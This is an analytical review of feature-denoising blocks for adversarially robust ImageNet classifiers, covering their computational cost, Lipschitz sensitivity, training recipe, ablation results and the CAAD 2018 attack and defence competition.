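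The number of pairwise weights grows with the square of the number of positions, so almost all of the computation is in res2. The table counts the multiplications for the weights and weighted sums for one 224×224 image, leaving out the embeddings and the final 1×1 convolution. The last column gives the count for the dot-product version when the network computes M first.

| Stage | Positions | Channels | Pairwise weights | Multiplications using pairwise weights | Multiplications using M |
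|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| res2 | 56×56 | 256 | 9,834,496 | 5.04 billion | 0.41 billion |
| res3 | 28×28 | 512 | 614,656 | 0.63 billion | 0.41 billion |
| res4 | 14×14 | 1,024 | 38,416 | 0.08 billion | 0.41 billion |
| res5 | 7×7 | 2,048 | 2,401 | 0.01 billion | 0.41 billion |

Computing M first reduces the dot-product filter's computation by a factor of about 12 at res2 but increases it at res4 and res5. This shortcut does not work for the Gaussian version because the softmax requires every pairwise weight. Adversarial training repeats the filter's computation at every attack step.

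In one experiment, Xie and colleagues added a Gaussian block after each of the 50 residual blocks of a ResNet-152. To keep the computation manageable, they used a subsampling method from Wang and colleagues. A 2×2 max-pooling step shrinks the map that supplies x_j, keeping the largest value of each channel in each 2×2 square, while x_i still comes from the full map. The block still produces an output for every position, but each output averages over a quarter as many vectors. At res2, this reduces the number of weights from 9.8 million to about 2.5 million.

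Max pooling is an odd choice for a denoising filter because it keeps peaks. A spike at one position in a 56×56 map is one of 3,136 values, but after pooling it is one of 784, so its share of a plain average is four times as large. Average pooling would shrink the map equally without increasing the spike's share.

### Whether the filter limits sensitivity

A filter offers some guaranteed protection if there is a fixed limit on how much it can magnify a change in its input. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed K times the change in its input, and the smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. A mean filter has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when a change is measured by its largest value, because averaging cannot increase the largest change. The null block also has a Lipschitz constant, which depends only on W.

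The Gaussian filter has no such limit over all possible inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this for dot-product self-attention. The proof sets aside the learned map that self-attention applies to the averaged vectors, because that map is linear and cannot cause the lack of a limit. The rest of the operation is a softmax-weighted average of the inputs, which is the same computation as Xie and colleagues' Gaussian filter.

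The argument is short for one channel. If x_i = 0, position i gives every position the same weight, and its output is the mean. If x_i increases slightly, the weights start to shift towards the larger values. With identity embeddings, the rate at which output i changes is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i} = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{1}{N}$$

where Var(x) is the variance of the values across the map. The variance can be arbitrarily large, so the rate of change can be too. For x = (0, 0, 0, 1), the rate at the first position is about 0.44, so the filter shrinks a small change there. For x = (0, 0, 0, 10), it is 19. A strong activation in one place can therefore make the filter very sensitive to tiny changes somewhere else. The output always stays between the smallest and largest input values, but it can move quickly within that range.

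The dot-product version has the same weakness and lacks that restriction on its range. Its output grows with the cube of the input, so doubling every activation makes the filtered map eight times as large. In the example with a 10, its rate of change at the first position is 25.

These results do not show that a trained denoising block is fragile, because pixel values are bounded. A network with fixed weights can therefore produce only a bounded range of features, and both filters have a finite Lipschitz constant within that range. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the inputs solves the formal problem but warn that the constant may still be too large to be useful. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) similarly treats the size of the input range as a way to control how abruptly attention can change.

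Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, for n input vectors of length at most R, the constant is at most about √n times a factor that depends on R and the attention weights. In a denoising block, n is the number of positions, so √n is 7 at res5 and 56 at res2. They also measured the sensitivity of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2. It grew roughly as n^(1/4) on ordinary text, but as √n on inputs constructed to maximise it. Measurements on ordinary inputs can therefore underestimate the worst-case sensitivity, which is what matters for adversarial robustness.

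Transformers limit R by normalising each vector before or after attention. The batch normalisation in a ResNet does not do this, because at test time it only rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. The factor in front of √n could therefore be large in a denoising block, although adversarial training may keep it small by penalising networks that react strongly to small changes. Sensitivity also depends on how the block distributes its attention weights for a particular image. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) criticises earlier bounds for using only the sizes of the inputs and weights, and argues that the softmax scores are important to local sensitivity.

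Kim and colleagues also proposed a version of attention that is Lipschitz continuous for any inputs. It replaces the dot product with a negative squared Euclidean distance and uses the same embedding for both vectors, which brings it closer to the original non-local means. In their language-modelling tests, changing the similarity measure barely reduced performance, and sharing the embedding reduced it a little. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant still grows with the number of positions N, slightly faster than √N under the Euclidean norm.

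*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, confirms that standard attention has only local limits on its sensitivity, which grow with the number and size of the inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) lists other possible ways to limit sensitivity, including rescaled attention scores and cosine similarity. Xie and colleagues used none of these, so their filter has no useful built-in guarantee, and any robustness it adds has to be measured as higher accuracy under attack.

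## The training recipe and the original white-box results

To measure what the blocks add, Xie and colleagues trained ResNets with and without them using the same recipe, then attacked both with up to 2,000 steps of PGD. The recipe deserves as much attention as the blocks, because even the network trained without them was far more robust than earlier ImageNet defences.

### Training on attacked images only

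For each batch, PGD generates adversarial images against the network's current weights. Each image gets a random wrong class as its target, and the attack takes 30 steps of size 1 with ε = 16. The attack starts from the clean images in 20% of batches and from random points within ε of them in the other 80%. The optimiser then updates the weights once, using only the attacked images.

Thirty steps let almost any pixel reach almost any value in the budget, since crossing from one edge to the other takes 32.

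Engstrom and colleagues had criticised ALP for departing from the min-max objective by training partly on clean images and by using a targeted attack in training. Xie and colleagues dropped the clean images but kept the targeted attack. Their white-box tests also use targeted attacks, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to untargeted ones.

Leaving out clean images was crucial. Kannan and colleagues had mixed them in because this worked better in their tests than following the min-max objective literally. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, checked this with the same public code and a plain ResNet-152. Against 10 steps of PGD, the network reached 56.2% robust accuracy when trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and 52.5% when trained on attacked images only. Against 2,000 steps, it reached 20.9% with the mixture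 and 39.2% with attacked images only. Kannan and colleagues' ImageNet tests used at most 10 steps, so they could easily have missed the problem.

Xie and Yuille blame batch normalisation for the drop in robust accuracy when clean images are added to the training data. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its mean and variance across the batch. These statistics differ between clean and attacked images, so a mixed batch gives values that suit neither. When they normalised the two kinds of image separately, accuracy against a 2,000-step attack recovered to 38.3%.

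### Computing cost

Each batch contains 4,096 images, split across 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Training lasts 110 epochs (passes through the training set), and the learning rate falls by a factor of ten at epochs 35, 70 and 95. The recipe also uses label smoothing of 0.1, which redistributes a tenth of the true class's target probability evenly over all classes.

A full training run used about 141 million attacked images, which took more than 4 billion attack steps to produce. Training took about 38 hours for the plain ResNet-101 and 52 hours, or roughly 6,700 GPU-hours, for the plain ResNet-152. Kannan and colleagues used about 7,600 GPU-hours on an older type of GPU. Xie and colleagues give no training time for the networks with denoising blocks.

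When Xie and Yuille trained with 5 larger attack steps instead of 30, which needs about a fifth of the computation, accuracy against a 2,000-step attack fell from 39.2% to 35.9%. That loss is about as large as the gain from the denoising blocks, so comparing networks trained with different numbers of steps could easily hide or exaggerate the blocks' effect. ImageNet experiments are still limited by computation, and *Generalist++* (2025) used only 3 PGD steps at ε = 4 to reduce it.

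### Accuracy under random-targeted PGD

Xie and colleagues tested on all 50,000 validation images at ε = 16, with a random target class and a random starting point for each image. The step size was 1, except in the 10-step attack, where it was 1.6. They also tried one-step attacks and iterative attacks with momentum, and found PGD the strongest. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the change from adding the blocks to the ResNet-152.

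| PGD steps | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 with four blocks | Gain from blocks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 43.2 | 46.1 | 49.9 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 35.8 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 3.4 |

The Gaussian non-local blocks used here add between 3 and about 4 points however long the attack runs, which is the most encouraging result in the paper. If the blocks had only slowed PGD down, the gap should have closed as the number of steps grew. Going from 101 to 152 layers adds 2.8 points at 10 steps and 3.4 at 2,000, so the four blocks help about as much as 51 extra layers.

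All three curves flatten after the first hundred steps. The plain ResNet-152's accuracy rises from 38.9% to 39.2% at the last increase in steps. Running this version of PGD for longer would probably find few additional adversarial examples, though a different attack could find more.

The 10-step figures are the best known, but they overstate every network's robustness. A pixel that starts at a random point may be up to 32 units from the edge of the budget that the attacker wants it to reach. Ten steps of 1.6 cover only 16 units, enough for about half of the pixels. Twenty steps of 1 are enough for about 63%, and 30 steps for about 94%. This may explain why accuracy drops more between 20 and 30 steps than between 10 and 20. The 2,000-step figures are a better guide to robustness, but attacking the full validation set this way takes 100 million forward and backward passes, about 70% as many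 as an ordinary 110-epoch training run.

### Could the gain be chance?

A gap of three points is too large to come from the choice of test images. With 50,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the difference between two networks has one of at most about 0.3 points.

Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Training the same network twice gives different weights, because the initial weights and image order are random. Xie and colleagues trained the plain ResNet-152 three times on clean images, and its accuracy varied by only 0.09 points. They did not report any repeated adversarial runs. Xie and Yuille list the same figures for their plain ResNet-152, which suggests that it is the same network and not a second run.

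Results from other papers suggest that accuracy varies between training runs by well under three points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an experiment by Picard, who trained a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images with 50 random seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 points, and the best and worst runs were 0.5 points apart. For adversarial training, *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy against 100-step PGD ranging from 52.3% to 52.8%.

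The closest evidence of how much accuracy varies by chance on ImageNet at ε = 16 comes from a batch-size experiment by Xie and Yuille. They trained five otherwise identical networks with batches of 512 to 8,192 images, and accuracy against a 2,000-step attack ranged from 41.9% to 43.3%. Even if chance caused the whole 1.4-point spread, it would be less than half of the gain from the blocks, so the gain is probably real. But with one run per network, its true size could easily differ from the reported figure by half a point or more.

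### Where the 27.8-point rise over ALP comes from

In their abstract, Xie and colleagues compare their 55.7% with ALP's 27.9%, a rise of 27.8 points. The plain ResNet-152 accounts for 24.6 of those points, and the denoising blocks account for the other 3.2, about 12% of the rise.

The 24.6 points do not measure the benefit of one training method over another. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing whole systems, since ALP used an Inception-v3 network and a different implementation. The tests differed too. Kannan and colleagues ran a suite of eight kinds of attack, some aimed at the class the network considered least likely, and reported the lowest accuracy. (The 27.9% was also in doubt by then, because Engstrom and colleagues had reduced the released ALP model to 0.6%.)

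Xie and Yuille later made a fairer comparison by retraining ALP. With the original ALP settings and a ResNet-101, they measured 38.1% accuracy against 10-step PGD, 10 points above the published figure for Inception-v3. With a ResNet-152 and Xie and colleagues' recipe, but still with clean images and the logit-pairing loss, ALP reached 48.8%, 3.7 points below the plain ResNet-152 trained only on attacked images. Most of the apparent advantage over ALP at 10 steps therefore came from the network, the training settings and the way of testing.

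Against the longer, 2,000-step attack, ALP under the new recipe scored 23.0%, 16 points below plain adversarial training. It would have scored 3.3% if the training attack had used 10 steps instead of 30. Xie and colleagues' baseline was therefore a real advance over ALP, but the 10-step comparison in their abstract is a poor measure of that advance.

### Accuracy on clean images

The blocks also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images by 3.0 points, from 62.32% for the plain ResNet-152 to 65.30%. After standard training, the same two architectures scored 78.91% and 79.08%, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 points for the plain network and 13.8 points for the network with blocks. Both losses are within the range that Bunzel found among public ImageNet models at ε = 4, which ran from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

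Much of the blocks' gain in robust accuracy may come from better classification in general rather than greater resistance to perturbations, because a network that classifies more clean images correctly has more correct answers to keep under attack. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly estimates the share it keeps, assuming that attacks rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. The blocks raise this ratio only from 0.84 to 0.85 at 10 attack steps, and from 0.63 to 0.65 at 2,000. If the ratio had not changed, the higher clean accuracy would still have produced 2.5 of the 3.2 points gained at 10 steps and 1.9 of the 3.4 points gained at 2,000.

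This calculation suggests a cause for the gain but doesn't establish it, because higher clean accuracy doesn't always bring higher robust accuracy. The denoising blocks improved both, but the two often move in opposite directions. For example, when Xie and Yuille cut the training attack to 5 steps, clean accuracy rose by 4.7 points while accuracy against a 2,000-step attack fell by 3.3 points.

The blocks added just 0.17 points after standard training, which Xie and colleagues consider no significant difference, so they are not simply a better architecture for recognising photographs. They seem to help the network especially to fit attacked images, and what it learns from those images also helps on clean ones. Xie and colleagues took the contrast between standard and adversarial training as support for their explanation, because the blocks should matter only when there is adversarial noise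 to remove. But if a network is too small for the harder task of classifying attacked images, extra layers of other kinds would also help.

Greater depth has a similar effect. In *RobArch* (2023), replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152 under a fast version of adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 56.1% to 61.6%, and accuracy against 10-step PGD at ε = 4 from 30.4% to 35.9%. Xie and Yuille trained networks with up to 638 layers at ε = 16 and found that robust accuracy was still rising, although extra depth had almost stopped helping networks trained on clean images. They concluded that even a ResNet-152 is too shallow for adversarial training.

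### Other ways to gain three points

The table compares the denoising blocks with several changes that Xie and Yuille made to the same recipe. All figures are percentages, and the PGD attack uses random targets and ε = 16.

| Network and training | Clean images | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-152, original recipe | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3 | 55.7 | 42.6 |
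| With equal numbers of clean and attacked images | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| With 5 attack steps in training | 67.0 | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| With stored normalisation statistics in the last 10 epochs | 62.1 | 52.4 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-338, also with stored statistics | 65.4 | 55.5 | 44.6 |

Batch normalisation normally uses the statistics of the current batch during training and stored averages at test time. Xie and Yuille found that the two had not fully converged by the end of adversarial training, so they switched to the stored averages for the last 10 epochs. This raised accuracy against 2,000-step attacks by 3.0 points, to within 0.4 points of the network with denoising blocks, without adding layers or computation. It did not help against 10-step attacks or on clean images, where the blocks did help.

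Adding four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 matched or beat adding 186 layers under attack, although the two comparisons start from slightly different baselines. Under the original recipe, the blocks raised accuracy by 3.0 points on clean images, 3.2 under a 10-step attack and 3.4 under a 2,000-step attack. Going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338, with stored statistics in both cases, raised it by 3.3, 3.1 and 2.4 points.

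Xie and Yuille did not train a network with both the denoising blocks and the stored statistics. If the blocks partly compensate for the mismatch in normalisation, they would add less than three points to the improved recipe.

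## What each part of the block contributes

The denoising block combines a filter, a 1×1 convolution and a residual connection. To find out which of these the three-point gain depends on, Xie and colleagues tried simpler filters and removed each part in turn. They also trained most of the variants on clean images to see whether the blocks help when there is no attack.

### Bilateral, mean and median filters

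Non-local means averages over the whole feature map. The simpler filters use only Ω(i), the 3×3 window centred on position i. The bilateral filter is the non-local formula with its sum restricted to that window:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

Xie and colleagues tried it with both Gaussian and dot-product weights. The mean filter gives all nine positions the same weight, and the median filter takes the middle value of each channel k separately:

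$$y_i = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} x_j, \qquad\qquad y_{i,k} = \mathrm{median}\{x_{j,k} : j\in\Omega(i)\}$$

Suppose one channel has an edge between the second and third columns of a window, and an outlier of 3 at the centre:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2\\ 0 & 3 & 2\\ 0 & 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the outlier, the centre would be 0 like the rest of the left side. The table gives each filter's output at the centre with and without the outlier. The bilateral filter's outputs are for embeddings that leave the values unchanged.

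| Filter | Centre is 0 | Centre is 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Bilateral, Gaussian weights | 0.67 | 2.87 |

The mean filter reduces the outlier's effect to 0.33 but spreads that amount to all nine positions whose windows contain the outlier. It also blurs the edge, so the output is 0.67 even without the outlier. The median removes the outlier completely and keeps the edge sharp, but it would also delete a real feature that fills fewer than five of the nine positions, such as a thin line or the corner of a larger shape.

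The bilateral filter barely alters the outlier, because the exponential gives the strongest activation most of the weight. Learned embeddings could change this. Still, these filters treat an isolated outlier very differently, so if all of them improve robustness, removing outliers is probably not the reason.

### Filters compared with blocks that have no filter

Xie and colleagues compared blocks by adding four of the same kind to a ResNet-152. They trained each network on attacked images and tested it against random-targeted PGD with 10 to 100 steps at ε = 16. They tried six filters: mean, median, and the Gaussian and dot-product versions of both the bilateral filter and non-local means.

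The two controls were the null block, which has no filter, and the bottleneck block, which is the ordinary residual block of the deeper ResNets. Adding four bottleneck blocks turns a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-164.

All six filters beat the plain network and both controls. The Gaussian non-local version did best, and the dot-product version was slightly behind. Extra bottleneck blocks also helped, but less than any of the filters.

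The sizes of most of these gaps are less certain, because Xie and colleagues plot nine curves but print values for only three. Two of these are for the plain network and the one with Gaussian non-local blocks. The third is for an intermediate network, not identified in the text, that scores 53.5% at 10 steps and 43.4% at 100. If this network is the stronger of the two controls, the non-local filter adds about two points more than extra blocks of any kind would. The plot is too coarse to rank the local filters reliably.

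Small gaps mean little without repeated training runs, but the overall order is more informative. If all eight kinds of added block worked equally well, the six filters would take the top six places by chance only one time in 28.

The controls match the filters only in some respects. The table shows how much computation each of four added blocks requires for a 224×224 image. The calculations follow the model code that Xie and colleagues released, which Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) reuse in *Feature Space Attack*. The last column shows which part of the feature map each output position uses.

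| Four added blocks | Added parameters | Multiplications | Reach |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Null | 5.6 million | 0.8 billion | One position |
| Mean, median or dot-product bilateral | 5.6 million | 0.8 billion | 3×3 |
| Bottleneck | 5.9 million | 0.9 billion | 3×3 |
| Non-local, dot product | 5.6 million | 1.7 billion | Whole map |
| Non-local, Gaussian | 11.1 million | 6.0 billion | Whole map |

The best-performing network therefore had about twice as many added parameters as either control, and its blocks needed about seven times as much computation as the bottlenecks. The dot-product version is better evidence that the filter itself helps. It has as many added parameters as the null version and needs only twice as much computation as the bottlenecks, yet it performs nearly as well as the Gaussian version. This comparison supports Xie and colleagues' conclusion that extra parameters are not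 the main reason for the improvement.

The null block is a weaker control for capacity than one would expect from its parameter count. In the released code, no activation function follows a denoising block, and the next layers are 1×1 convolutions or, after res5, average pooling and the classifier. These operations are all linear, as is a null block at test time, so the next layers could absorb its weights exactly. A network with null blocks therefore cannot compute anything that a plain ResNet-152 could not. The null block tests whether redundant weights make training easier, while only the bottleneck blocks test whether a more expressive network would do as well as one with denoising blocks.

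The mean filter's success is the most surprising result in the comparison. Xie and colleagues had expected it to do worse than the weighted filters because it blurs structure. It is also linear, equivalent to a 3×3 convolution with the same weight at all nine positions. A bottleneck, which has activation functions and a 3×3 convolution whose weights can differ across the window, helped less. Building some smoothing into the network may therefore be more useful than giving it more freedom. This comparison is the best support for the idea of denoising in these experiments, but it is limited to white-box attacks, because the local filters had no convincing advantage over the null block against black-box attacks.

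### Removing the 1×1 convolution or the residual connection

Xie and colleagues ran the removal tests only on the Gaussian non-local block. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under the same random-targeted attack at ε = 16.

| ResNet-152 | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain | 52.5 | 41.7 |
| With four complete blocks | 55.7 | 45.5 |
| Without the 1×1 convolutions | 52.1 | 36.8 |
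| Without the residual connections | Training failed | Training failed |

Without the 1×1 convolution, the block adds the filtered map directly to the original one. The network then does no better than the plain ResNet-152 against 10 attack steps. At 100 steps, its accuracy is 4.9 points lower, below even the plain ResNet-101's 38.7%. The filter is unchanged, so filtering the features alone is not enough to make the network more robust.

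Xie and colleagues conclude that the network has to learn how to combine the filtered and original features. Besides setting a balance between the two, the 1×1 convolution can strengthen the filtered map, move it into other channels or subtract it from the original. Subtracting a smoothed map sharpens the features, which is the opposite of denoising. Xie and colleagues do not report the learned convolution weights, so the test doesn't show which of these operations the blocks perform. It shows that the filtered map contains something useful to later layers, but not that the blocks clean the features.

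Part of the drop may also come from how training starts. In the released code, a batch normalisation layer follows the 1×1 convolution, and its scale starts at zero. A complete block therefore leaves its input unchanged at first, and training gradually brings in the filtered map. Xie and colleagues do not say whether they removed this layer along with the convolution. If they did, the filtered map entered at full strength from the first update, which could have made training harder regardless of noise.

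At 10 attack steps, removing the 1×1 convolutions appears only to cancel the benefit of the blocks. But between 10 and 100 steps, accuracy falls by 15.3 points without the convolutions, compared with 10.2 points for the complete blocks and 10.8 for the plain network. Xie and colleagues stopped this comparison at 100 steps, so the ranking of the other variants could also change under longer attacks.

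Removing the residual connection made training unstable, and the loss did not decrease. The Gaussian filter's starting weights may explain this. The released code initialises the embeddings with small random values, so the softmax at first gives every position almost the same weight, and each output is close to the average of the whole map. Without the original features, later layers would receive nearly the same vector everywhere and lose most of the information about where things are in the image. This failure shows that the non-local block needs its residual connection, but it is not evidence about noise. A 3×3 filter keeps much more of the layout and might have trained without the connection.

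### The same blocks after training on clean images

The table shows how far the other networks differed from the plain ResNet-152's 78.91% on clean images after standard training.

| Added to ResNet-152 | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing, second run | +0.05 |
| Nothing, third run | −0.04 |
| Four bottleneck blocks | +0.13 |
| Four null blocks | +0.15 |
| Four mean blocks | +0.01 |
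| Four median blocks | −0.12 |
| Four Gaussian bilateral blocks | +0.15 |
| Four Gaussian non-local blocks | +0.17 |

None of these differences exceeds the standard error of about 0.2 points, and the null blocks did almost as well as the non-local ones. Only the median filter lowered accuracy, but the loss is too small to show that it removes information the classifier needs.

This fits Xie and colleagues' explanation, since clean images contain no adversarial noise for the blocks to remove. Xie and Yuille later found a sign that the noise persists in adversarial training. They examined 20 random channels in a res3 block of the ResNet-152 that normalised clean and attacked images separately, and found that attacked images produced larger means and variances. They consider this consistent with noisy features.

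One of Xie and colleagues' own results fits this explanation less well. Adding non-local blocks to a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy by 0.7 points even though neither training nor testing involved adversarial noise. So the blocks can also help in some other way, at least in a smaller network.

### Capacity and global context as other explanations

The ResNet-50 result makes sense if the blocks help whenever a network is too small for its task. A ResNet-50 can still improve on clean images, while a ResNet-152 has little left to gain on them but still does poorly on attacked images. Ordinary layers show the same contrast. The 186 extra layers in Xie and Yuille's ResNet-338 added 2.4 points against a 2,000-step attack, but only 0.5 points on clean images after standard training. Those layers are not denoisers, so a benefit that appears only in adversarial training is not specific evidence of denoising.

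The bottleneck control counts against this explanation, because it adds capacity and still does worse than every filter. But it adds only 12 layers, far fewer than 186. It rules out the possibility that any four extra blocks would do as well, but it doesn't test a larger increase in capacity under the same recipe.

A network that seems too small may instead be hard to optimise. *Exploring memorization in adversarial training* found that deep networks can memorise adversarial versions of their training images even when the labels are completely random, but that some training methods fail to converge in that setting. This suggests that optimisation can be the obstacle even when a network has enough capacity, although memorising a training set is not the same as classifying new images.

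Xie and Yuille found similar evidence when they retuned only the batch normalisation layers of their adversarially trained ResNet-152 on clean images for a few epochs. Accuracy on clean images rose from 62.3% to 73%, recovering almost two-thirds of what had been lost to adversarial training. The convolutions had evidently learned features that were useful for clean images, but the normalisation did not suit those images. The three percentage points that denoising blocks add to clean accuracy after adversarial training could therefore come partly from easier optimisation or better-scaled features.

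Non-local blocks also give each position access to the whole image, which is what Wang and colleagues designed them for. At the end of res2, convolutions and pooling let each position draw on a square of 35×35 pixels. A 3×3 filter or a bottleneck block widens this to 43×43, while a non-local block extends it to the full 224×224 image. The difference shrinks with depth, because the square is already 155 pixels wide at the end of res3 and larger than the image by the end of res4, although distant pixels may have little influence in practice.

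This wider view of the image can help even without denoising. *Global Context Networks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the non-local block with a simpler one that uses a single attention map for all positions, so it cannot denoise them individually. The paper reports a gain of 0.8 points over a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs, about as much as Xie and colleagues gained by adding denoising blocks to the same architecture.

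Global context cannot explain why the 3×3 filters also beat both controls under white-box attack. It could explain why non-local means did better than the 3×3 filters, and neither control rules this out because neither has the same reach. Cao and colleagues' simpler block would have been a useful third control in the adversarial experiments. If it had matched the non-local filter, that would have shown that the gain didn't require position-by-position denoising.

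## The 2018 adversarial attack and defence competition

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018 tested networks against images prepared by other teams, who had no access to the networks. An entry based on feature denoising won the defence track with 50.6% accuracy, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up.

GeekPwn, a hacking contest held in Shanghai and Las Vegas, hosted the competition. Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, who had co-written the ALP paper, directed it with Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. Registration ran from May to August 2018 and prizes totalled $100,000, according to TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), an article that GeekPwn sponsored. Nearly a hundred teams took part.

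### Tracks and rules

CAAD had one track each for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The attack programs that teams submitted received clean images and returned altered ones, and the defence programs returned a label for each image.

The rules closely followed those of a competition that Google Brain had organised for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the setting as a black box without probing, meaning that attackers could not send trial images to the defences. They had to craft images that fooled networks they had access to, known as surrogates, and rely on those images to fool the defences too.

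For the 2017 test, the organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret. CAAD 2018 also used a secret, ImageNet-like test set.

| | NIPS 2017 | CAAD 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | ε between 4 and 16 | ε = 32 |
| Time limit | 500 seconds per 100 images | 1,000 seconds per 1,000 images |
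| Defence score | Average over all attacks | All-or-nothing |

At ε = 32, an attacker can raise or lower a pixel's value by up to 32, a range that spans about a quarter of the brightness scale for most pixels. This was twice the maximum change that Xie and colleagues used in training. The time limit disadvantaged attackers who needed many gradient steps, although the organisers also provided a faster GPU.

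In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) mention only the first two changes. The description of the new score comes from Xie and colleagues, who named it "all-or-nothing".

### The all-or-nothing score

Let A be the set of attacks, N the number of images, and c(a, k) a value that is 1 if the defence labels image k correctly after attack a and 0 otherwise. The two scores are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N} c(a,k), \qquad \text{all-or-nothing} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A} c(a,k)$$

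Under the second score, an image counts only if the defence labels it correctly after every attack. Suppose three defences each face three attacks on four images. The table lists the images that each defence labels correctly.

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | 67% | 0% |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 50% | 50% |
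| C | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 75% | 25% |

Defence A scores zero because one attack defeats it completely. With 48 attacks, a defence that classified every image correctly under 47 of them and none under the last would average 97.9% and still score zero. Defence C's errors are spread across the attacks and fall on different images, so they add up. A defence that was 95% accurate against each of 48 attacks, with independent errors, would score only 8.5%. Real errors overlap more than independent ones would, because some images are hard to classify under any attack.

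The all-or-nothing score cannot exceed the accuracy against the most damaging attack. Kurakin and colleagues calculated this worst-case accuracy after the 2017 competition, and ranking entries by it would have changed the order. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser had won with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its worst-case accuracy was 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, had finished 24th.

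The new score is closer to the usual meaning of robustness, since a real attacker could try several methods and keep whichever works. It also depends on the number of attacks, because adding an attack can lower it but never raise it.

### Results of the defence track

GeekPwn (2018) announced the top five teams without their scores. Xie and colleagues published the scores of the five best entries.

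| Place | Team | Score |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | FAIR & JHU | 50.6% |
| 2 | TSAIL | 40.8% |
| 3 | ysharma1126 | 8.6% |
| 4 | dlight | 3.6% |
| 5 | Kunlin | 0.6% |

Xie and colleagues competed as FAIR & JHU, and Sharma and colleagues as ysharma1126. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, had won the 2017 competition with the guided denoiser. The track had more than 20 entries, and all but the top two scored below 10%.

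The winning entry was a ResNeXt-101 32×8 with a non-local denoising block after every residual block, 33 in all. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that splits each 3×3 convolution into parallel groups, here 32 of them. The entry ran one network once per image, whereas many defences in the 2017 competition combined several classifiers and several preprocessing methods.

### What the attacks looked like

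A momentum method won both attack tracks in 2017. It resembles PGD, but each step also follows the accumulated gradients of earlier steps, which keeps the direction steadier and helps the images transfer to other networks. It attacked several networks at once, on the theory that an image fooling all of them is more likely to fool an unknown one.

Sharma and colleagues first tried this method under the 2018 rules. To meet the time limit with eight surrogates, they had to cut it from 10 steps to 7, and it placed only seventh in a development round. For the untargeted track they switched to an adversarial transformation network, a network trained in advance to turn a clean image into an adversarial one. All the slow optimisation happens during this training, so the time limit hardly matters. They used a network trained for ε = 16 and doubled its perturbations.

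The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 1,000 development images. The last two rows are versions of the team's own defence.

| Defence | Clean images | Momentum attack | Transformation network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guided denoiser (first in 2017) | 98.3 | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| Random resizing and padding (second in 2017) | 97.1 | 28.5 | 0.1 |
| Two most significant bits | 89.3 | 39.6 | 2.0 |
| The same, with noise and a class rule | 85.1 | 44.2 | 42.0 |

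The best defences of the previous year were useless against the transformation network. At least one attack of this kind was in the 2018 competition, so any defence similar to those would have scored close to zero.

For the targeted track, Sharma and colleagues kept the momentum method but blurred the gradient at each step and randomly resized and padded the image. In their tests, the success rate against the guided denoiser rose from 0% to 62.0%. They could not explain why blurring the gradient worked so well.

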